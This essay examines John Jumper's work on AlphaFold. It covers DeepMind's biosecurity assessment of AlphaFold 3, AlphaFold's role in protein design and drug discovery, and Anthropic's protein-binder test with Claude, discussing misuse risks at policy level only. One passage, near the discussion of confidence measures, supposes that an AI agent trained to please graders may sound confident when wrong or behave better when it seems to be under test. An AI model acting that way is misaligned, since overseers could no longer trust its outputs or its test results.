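DeepMind published its assessment of AlphaFold 3's risks, *Our approach to biosecurity for AlphaFold 3*, on the day the model launched. Griffin, Howard and six colleagues, including Jumper, wrote it. The paper defines biosecurity as protection against natural outbreaks and laboratory accidents as well as deliberate attacks. Under this definition, a tool that helps researchers develop a malaria vaccine improves biosecurity, and much of the paper is about benefits of that kind.

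A DeepMind team assessed how likely and how large the possible harms and benefits were, and an internal council reviewed the assessment. The company also consulted more than 50 outside experts over the whole development of AlphaFold, in fields from DNA synthesis to virology and national security. In 2022, *DeepMind's AlphaFold Release Launches Era of 'Digital Biology' Powered by AI* noted that Hassabis had already spoken of more than 30 experts without detailing the risks they discussed. It is therefore unclear how many of the 50 considered AlphaFold 3 in particular.

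Griffin and colleagues compared AlphaFold 3 with resources that anyone could already use, including the PDB, which contains structures of proteins from viruses and other pathogens. They concluded that AlphaFold 3 was safe to release and led to no "material uplift in risk" compared with other readily available structure prediction tools.

This is plausible, because a user needs training to interpret a predicted structure and a laboratory to do anything with it. But outsiders can't check the conclusion, because the paper describes how DeepMind carried out the assessment but gives no test results. The company's scientific claims also give some reason to doubt it. In DeepMind's tests, AlphaFold 3 correctly predicted 76 per cent of interactions between proteins and small molecules, against 52 per cent for the best earlier software. Such a gain need not make the tool more dangerous if accuracy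 isn't what attackers lack, but outsiders would most want to see evidence for that assumption.

The block on viral sequences was a trial. Griffin and colleagues did not think AlphaFold 3 needed it, but they wanted to learn how to screen requests for more powerful future tools without hindering useful research. The block applies only to predictions made on the server. For the weights it released in November, DeepMind relies on choosing who receives them and on terms of use.

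Jumper has said very little about misuse. The only published remark that appears to be his alone is a paraphrase in Kahn's article. He told Kahn that the companies had consulted more than 50 experts and had concluded that the benefits of AlphaFold 3 far outweighed its marginal risk of helping someone create a bioweapon. He was reporting the companies' conclusion, which differs from the one in the paper he signed, because a tool could add a material risk and still do more good than harm. His signature is evidence that he accepted the assessment of AlphaFold 3, but it doesn't show how he would judge the risks of a different system.

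### AlphaFold as part of a design process

Part of Griffin and colleagues' case is that AlphaFold is not "a biodesign tool that can be used to design a new protein" and therefore needs a different approach to biosecurity. Most of the worry about specialised AI in biology had been about biological design tools, which propose new proteins or other biomolecules.

They are literally right, because AlphaFold doesn't propose sequences of its own, but it does help designers choose among them. Design programs can produce a great many candidate sequences, and making and testing each one in a laboratory is slow and expensive. So designers run the candidates through AlphaFold and keep those that it predicts will fold and bind as intended.

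In November 2025 Jumper said on Google DeepMind's podcast that AlphaFold had been "shockingly transformative" for protein design, and that people use it "as a proxy for nature". He was talking about useful proteins such as medicines, and the conversation did not cover misuse. Still, his account weakens the premise of the paper he had signed 18 months earlier, because if choosing among candidates is the hard part of design, a tool that makes the choice easier is in practice a design tool.

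Seeing this did not require hindsight, since Wankowicz and colleagues listed protein design among the uses of AlphaFold 2's open code in the same month. Griffin and colleagues acknowledge that AlphaFold has helped protein design, but they describe the connection as "a shared intellectual lineage", as if designers had borrowed only its ideas.

The distinction between prediction and design has some value. Someone who has only AlphaFold can't get a new molecule from it, and Jumper stresses that protein design is still unsolved and that every design has to be tested in the laboratory. But the danger of a release depends partly on which other tools people will combine it with, and an assessor can't learn that from the label "prediction tool".

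### Measuring against existing tools

There is a good argument for comparing a new tool with what is already available. If other tools offer nearly the same capability, withholding one more does little to stop an attacker and deprives researchers of its benefits. In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues want developers to evaluate such models before release, and they too think it important to ask how much risk a model adds beyond that of existing technology.

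Comparing each release only with the tools already available can miss a cumulative rise in risk, because each release becomes part of the comparison for the next. Suppose developers regard any increase in risk below 5 per cent as immaterial, and ten releases in a row each add 3 per cent to the existing risk. Every release would pass, but the total risk would rise by about 34 per cent, since 1.03^10 ≈ 1.34. These numbers are invented, but the basis for comparison has shifted in the same way for AlphaFold. AlphaFold 2 was among the tools already available when DeepMind assessed AlphaFold 3, and open reproductions of AlphaFold 3 are among those available now. To notice a cumulative rise, an assessor would have to compare each new tool with those available at a fixed date in the past as well as with the current state of the art.

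Two tools that each add little risk separately may add more when combined. Griffin and colleagues recognised this and listed evaluating "suites of biotechnologies" as possible future work. According to Pannu and colleagues, by 2025 none of the small studies in the field had tested how the risk changes when people combine LLMs, biological models and laboratory robots. They also reported that no third party had published a biosecurity assessment of a model trained on biological sequences or structures, which means that no independent check of DeepMind's judgment on AlphaFold 3 had been published.

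### What changed by 2026

In 2024 Griffin and colleagues cited a study by the research organisation RAND, which found that planning a biological attack was beyond the capabilities of the LLMs it tested. LLMs have since become much better at biology. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Richard Moulange, a biosecurity policy specialist at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, described a test of practical problem-solving in virology experiments. Expert virologists answered 22 per cent of the questions in their own specialities correctly, while the best AI model of early 2025 scored about 45 per cent. He also described a biological model that had written new genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and said that some of these genomes worked in the laboratory.

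The virology test doesn't measure manual skill, and neither result involves AlphaFold. But both results affect the 2024 reasoning. Kahn had found it reassuring that a person needs a fairly good understanding of biology to use AlphaFold 3 effectively. An LLM can now supply some of that understanding, so AlphaFold 3 may be useful to more people than it was at launch.

The AIxBio Global Forum's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks* (2025), signed by biosecurity and AI experts from several countries, warns that AI could make it easier for malicious people to cause harm with biology. It could also make it possible to create pathogens worse than any in nature, perhaps within a few years if developers don't build sufficient guardrails. This is expert judgement, and the signatories call the timing uncertain. Scientists had fully demonstrated only one of the worrying capabilities that Pannu and colleagues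 gave as examples.

Pannu and colleagues recommend testing for capabilities that could contribute to a pandemic rather than relying on lists of particular pathogens. Lists are easy to apply, but they miss new dangers and can make people feel safer than they are. DeepMind's trial on the AlphaFold Server used this kind of list to block a few viral proteins.

DeepMind had broadened its approach by July 2026, when it and Isomorphic Labs published *Our approach to bioresilience*. For models such as Gemini, the companies work out who might misuse the model and how, then test it, add safeguards and monitor its use. They are also adapting a watermark for AI-generated content to biology, to help companies that make DNA to order recognise risky AI-generated sequences. They report more than 15 partnerships with governments, biosecurity organisations and research groups over the previous year. The announcement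 appeared a month after Jumper said he was leaving and is credited only to the companies, so it is not evidence of his views.

It also describes how DeepMind now grants "trusted researchers" access to its latest systems for work on vaccines and other countermeasures, whereas in 2021 DeepMind let anyone download AlphaFold 2. Isomorphic Labs has set up a unit that will use IsoDDE on behalf of governments and non-profit organisations during outbreaks. Selective access may well reduce misuse, but it also protects Isomorphic's drug business, which was Kohli's stated reason for the limits in 2024. Scientists without access cannot easily tell whether they are excluded to prevent misuse or to protect that business.

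## What Jumper expects AI to do for science

Jumper's estimate of AlphaFold's effect is modest. He thinks it has made structural biology, the study of the shapes of biological molecules, 5 or 10 per cent faster overall. He gave this range in his talk to start-up founders and in a 2025 radio interview, Science Friday's *How Alphafold Has Changed Biology Research, 5 Years On*. On Google DeepMind's podcast he said 10 per cent, after the host suggested that "the most useful thing that AI has ever done" might be an understatement.

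The figure looks odd beside the speedup for a single protein. By Jumper's estimates, a structure that used to take about a year now takes five or ten minutes. Those times imply a speedup of roughly 50,000 to 100,000 times.

Both numbers can be right, because finding structures is only part of what structural biologists do. If one step takes a fraction f of the total time, and a tool makes that step s times as fast, then:

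overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

If the step takes 9 per cent of the time and becomes practically instant, the term f / s almost vanishes and the speed-up is 1 / 0.91, or about 1.1. A better predictor then saves hardly any more time, because the rest of the work takes as long as before.

The formula shows that Jumper's estimate is possible, but he didn't explain in any of these conversations how he arrived at it, and he introduced it to the founders with "I like to think". He also cites some 35,000 papers that refer to AlphaFold. These citations show that many scientists know about it and that a lot of them use it, but they don't measure how much time it saved. Measuring that would require comparing similar laboratories or projects with and without AlphaFold.

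The formula also assumes that scientists keep doing the same projects. Two groups studying how sperm attach to eggs used AlphaFold to test about 2,000 sperm surface proteins against known egg proteins, and both found the same candidate. Jumper said on the podcast that doing this by experiment, at a year and $100,000 per structure, would have taken two millennia. At those rates it would also have cost $200 million. This comparison overstates AlphaFold's advantage, because laboratories have cheaper ways to look for binding than determining 2,000 structures. But AlphaFold still made it easy to run a search that few groups would have attempted, and a percentage for the whole field doesn't capture that.

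### From prediction to discovery

Jumper described another study, of a human protein called midnolin, to Machine Learning Street Talk in enough detail to show what AlphaFold contributed and what the laboratory did. Almost nobody had studied midnolin. Cells break down proteins they no longer need, and genetic experiments had shown that a large group of proteins survived when researchers reduced the amount of midnolin. The researchers knew that midnolin did not work in the standard way, but they did not know how it recognised its targets.

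They ran AlphaFold on midnolin paired with each of about 500 proteins that had responded to the change. In about 40 per cent of the pairs, AlphaFold predicted the same arrangement, in which two parts of midnolin gripped a piece of the other protein like a clamp.

To test this hypothesis, the researchers took about ten of the proteins and removed the piece that AlphaFold had placed in the clamp. If the prediction was right, midnolin should no longer get rid of them. Nine behaved as expected. The tenth still broke down to some extent, but AlphaFold had predicted two places where midnolin could grip it, and when the researchers removed the second as well, the breakdown stopped.

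The tenth protein is the most persuasive because AlphaFold's output already contained the explanation for the apparent failure. The experiments show that these pieces are needed for the breakdown, but directly confirming that they sit in the clamp as predicted would take a measured structure. The researchers tested only about ten of some 200 predicted pairs, so the success rate applies to the rest only if those ten were typical. All these numbers come from Jumper's recollection of other people's work.

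He told the founders about a case in which the prediction was mediocre. A laboratory at MIT was working with a natural "molecular syringe", a protein complex that injects other proteins into cells, and had tried more than a hundred ways to change which cells it attached to. AlphaFold's prediction showed leg-like parts at one end. The researchers guessed that these recognised the target cell, replaced them with a designed protein, and got the syringe to deliver proteins to chosen cells in a mouse's brain. Jumper uses the story to argue that scientists don't have to confirm every prediction by determining the structure in the traditional way before they use it. The MIT group could directly test whether their change retargeted the syringe.

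### What "solved" meant

After the 2020 contest, John Moult of CASP said that AlphaFold 2 had "largely solved" the protein folding problem, and headlines claimed it would change everything. Saplakoglu (2024) reports in *How AI Revolutionized Protein Science, but Didn’t End It* that AI tools still could not simulate how proteins change over time or model them inside cells, where they function. Paul Adams, a structural biologist at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, said that AlphaFold "changed everything and nothing".

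The critics are right that CASP set a narrower problem than the headlines implied, and Jumper concedes most of this. "We are not a model of the entire cell", he told Machine Learning Street Talk, and he described AlphaFold as a predictor of one kind of experiment. On the podcast he called structure prediction solved with an asterisk. He told Science Friday that some proteins have floppy regions with no fixed structure, and that AlphaFold has much more difficulty with fast-evolving proteins, such as some from viruses.

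Jumper also accepts that AlphaFold is insensitive to single amino acid changes. This matters for medicine because many inherited diseases come from such changes. When he says that AlphaFold helps explain why a mutation makes a patient ill, he means that a doctor or biologist can see where in the protein the mutation lies, for example at a spot where the protein binds to another one. They can't enter the mutated sequence and expect the new prediction to show the damage.

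Jumper concedes the most about AI's limits when he discusses drugs. Determining a protein structure costs about $100,000 and developing a drug about a billion, so one structure accounts for roughly a ten-thousandth of the cost. AlphaFold 3 helps show how a drug binds to a protein, but a drug must also dissolve, get into cells, survive the liver and not poison the patient. Even after all that work, Jumper says, 90 per cent of drugs fail in clinical trials, often because nobody understands the disease well enough. Raising the success rate from one in ten to two in ten would halve the number of candidates that researchers have to put through trials for each approved drug, which would save far more money than cheaper structures could.

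Blocking a protein can also be a mistake. Jumper's example is a protein that carries cholesterol around the body and may contribute to heart disease. Scientists had a blurry image of it from cryo-electron microscopy, which photographs frozen molecules. AlphaFold's prediction fitted the image and supplied the atomic detail. But the body needs to move fatty molecules, so a drug that simply blocked the protein would probably do harm.

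In November 2025, Science Friday's host asked Jumper why AI had not yet produced a marketable drug. He replied that drug discovery was not his expertise, that drugs typically take seven years or more, and that AlphaFold 2 was only five years old. This answer is fair for now, but it will weaken as AlphaFold 2 gets older.

Jumper sometimes oversells AlphaFold. He told Machine Learning Street Talk that it predicts "nature level science with the press of a button", meaning results that journals like Nature would publish, though he immediately limited this to the structure of a specific protein. Papers on a structure usually also explain what the protein does with it, and as the midnolin study shows, working that out still takes people and experiments.

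### Predict, control, understand

Jumper distinguishes between prediction, control and understanding, which people often conflate when they talk about scientific AI. Prediction means saying in advance what a measurement will show. Control means making the measurement come out as you want, at 17 in his example. Understanding is close to prediction, but a person has to be able to make the prediction from a few facts that would fit on an index card and that they can pass on to someone else.

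By this definition, AlphaFold predicts and may help with control, but people have to develop the understanding themselves. They can look for patterns in the predicted structures and run experiments on the network.

On the podcast, Jumper called the demand that we understand a system perfectly before using it "honestly kind of a weird demand". He argued that science has never worked that way. Early crystallographers did not know whether a protein packed into a crystal had the same shape as one floating in liquid. They used the method anyway, and later experiments showed that the shapes were usually the same. Aircraft engineers know the equations of airflow but still build wind tunnels.

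To decide whether to trust a particular answer, Jumper would rather look at AlphaFold's confidence measures than rely on interpretability, the study of how a network reaches its answers. He would still like to see much more interpretability work on AlphaFold, both to build better versions and to find out why it works on such a wide range of proteins. But he doubts that it will give people the reassurance they expect from it.

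This is convincing for AlphaFold used on natural proteins. Scientists can compare thousands of its confidence scores with measured structures, and predicting a protein's shape does not change it. But a confidence score is only known to be reliable on cases like those used to check it. Protein design already makes this condition harder to meet, because a designer who keeps only the best-scoring candidates will tend to pick ones whose scores are mistakenly high.

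The problem gets worse with general-purpose AI that acts on its own. An AI agent can change its surroundings and end up in situations that no test covered. If its training rewarded answers that looked right to a grader, it may also have learned to sound confident when it is wrong, or to behave better when it seems to be under test. Good test results are then weaker evidence, and it becomes more valuable to know something about what goes on inside the system. This doesn't require perfect understanding, so Jumper can still object to demands for that. But his alternative, checking how often the system is right, works best when errors are easy to find and the system has no incentive to hide them.

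### Language models and specialised systems

In 2022, Jumper told the podcast that the techniques of the day were still far short of a real artificial intelligence that could think and make decisions. The host played him the clip in November 2025 and asked whether he had changed his mind. He didn't quite answer, but he still wouldn't use the word "think" for AlphaFold, and he considered the distance to human-level AI "almost beside the point" as long as the systems were reliable enough to be useful. He noted that people once thought a machine able to play chess would be nearly intelligent, but chess turned out not to lead to machines that read and write.

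In Chemistry World's *AlphaFold developer says AI is just getting started in science* (2024), Jumper hoped that people would eventually see AlphaFold as "just one of many" AI systems that mattered for biology. The following year he told the founders that the most exciting question was how general AI for science would become. He expected that it would eventually produce very broad systems rather than a few narrow successes.

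Part of his reason is that AlphaFold 2 could do things nobody had trained it for. Two days after the code came out, the researcher Yoshitaka Moriwaki joined two proteins into one chain with filler between them and asked AlphaFold for the structure. If the two proteins folded against each other, they probably stuck together in nature. DeepMind's team was still building a system for this purpose, but according to Jumper the trick was already the best method in the world. He concludes that a network can't become extremely good at predicting structures without learning deeper facts about how proteins interact.

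He thinks the same happens in LLMs. They learn concepts because they get very good at predicting the next word, and a network that predicts only moderately well doesn't learn them. In his view, special components for each ability that intelligence seems to need have mattered far less than people expected five years ago, though researchers are often tempted to build them. This sounds like the bitter lesson he dislikes, although he also says that nobody knows how to get these abilities with little effort. Progress tends to follow the logarithm of effort, so if one step of improvement takes ten times the effort, two steps take a hundred times. Text on the internet is also finite, so at some point developers can't just add more data.

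Jumper's example is memory, a weakness that engineers have worked around with software outside the network. An LLM can write notes for itself and look them up later, and software can keep reminding it of its task. But researchers have not worked out how to train these habits into the network so that it remembers well without the extra software. Machine Learning Street Talk published this remark in June 2026 but recorded it earlier.

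Jumper most wants to see LLMs fused with specialised predictors. In November 2025 he told Science Friday that LLMs were "shockingly effective at scientific discourse" but not yet as good as a human specialist. He said a model that could reason in language and also predict proteins as well as AlphaFold would be transformative "in a few years", if researchers could make it work. On the podcast that month, he said he wanted one model that understood both protein structures and the whole biological literature, rather than just an LLM that runs AlphaFold as a tool, which he called the easy thing to say.

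He doesn't expect this to lead to a simulated cell, because biologists lack even a complete list of a cell's parts. Some questions, such as how life began, may remain unanswerable because the data no longer exist. For other questions, he expects AI to rule out unlikely hypotheses so scientists can focus their experiments on the better ones.

### Claude's protein binders

Nine months after those interviews, Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) reported a test in which the company asked two versions of its LLM, Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.8, to design binders, small proteins that latch onto a given target protein. Many medicines work by binding to a target. The evidence comes from the company Jumper had recently chosen to join, but two outside firms, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made and tested the designs.

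Claude started with a long set of instructions from Anthropic. It chose where on each target to aim, ran publicly available design and structure prediction programs, and selected 30 designs per target. People approved its requests for network access and kept the computers running, but gave no further scientific advice. In total, 354 of 1,320 designs bound, and Claude succeeded on 14 of 15 targets.

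| Set-up | Share of designs that bound |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, all targets in one 48-hour session | 22.6% |
| Mythos Preview, all targets in one 48-hour session | 26.7% |
| Mythos Preview, each target separately | 35.1% |
| Typical design campaign, according to Anthropic | 10–15% |

In the separate sessions, 40 per cent of Mythos Preview's designs for RBX1, a target from an earlier design competition, bound to it, compared with 3.7 per cent of the human entries. Its top design also bound more tightly than the competition's winner. But none of 90 designs for maltose-binding protein, whose smooth surface is hard to bind to, was confirmed to bind. Only Opus 4.8, supposedly a weaker model, designed a protein that bound TNFα, an inflammation protein that several expert groups had struggled with, and Anthropic doesn't know why.

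The results are strong, but it is hard to tell how much of the improvement is due to Claude's judgement. The 10 to 15 per cent figure comes from a public database of other people's campaigns, which had different targets, budgets and software. In the 48-hour sessions, Claude could use up to 12,500 hours on Nvidia H100 chips, equivalent to about 260 chips running continuously. A fairer test would give human experts, or a simple script, the same programs and computing time.

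The result only partly supports Jumper's forecast. Claude ran specialised programs as tools, which he had called the easy thing to say, and this proved more useful than his remark suggested. But the knowledge of protein structure remained largely in the separate programs, so this was not the deeper fusion he hoped for. Binding was also a part of protein design that he already considered far advanced. In November 2025 he said that people had become "really, really good" at getting proteins to stick where they wanted, but that work on enzymes, which must drive a reaction quickly and many times over, was still at an early stage. He didn't expect protein design to seem incredibly difficult in 15 years. The binder results fit that forecast but provide little evidence about enzymes.

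They are also relevant to his trust in confidence measures. Every design had passed Claude's computer screening before laboratory testing, but about two thirds or more failed to bind. Anthropic points out that a good binder is only the first step towards a drug, and that this type of small protein is not a standard medicine.

A second test in the same report illustrates the arithmetic behind Jumper's 10 per cent. Claude Opus 5 took 23 minutes to process a laboratory's raw data from nuclear magnetic resonance, a method for checking a chemical's identity. The laboratory's own report had arrived four days after the first measurement. But the laboratory recorded only about two minutes of hands-on processing per spectrum, so most of those four days went on other things.

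### No public position on AI risk

In these three long interviews, Jumper says nothing about alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend), catastrophic risk, regulation or a pause in AI development. No interview since he announced his move has turned up, nor has any statement from him on these subjects. When Science Friday asked about the electricity and water that AI data centres use, he said that LLMs weren't his area. He made a comparison only for AlphaFold, saying it uses far less electricity than determining the same structures by experiment, and left the rest to economists.

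Hassabis and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which calls for making it a global priority to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. Amodei also signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), in which 1,386 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Jumper is not among the prominent signatories of either statement, but this doesn't mean he disagreed. In a copy of the July *Pacing the Frontier* list posted by akrolsmir (2026), 267 of the 1,134 signatures are anonymous, and Jumper had said he would take a break before starting at Anthropic.
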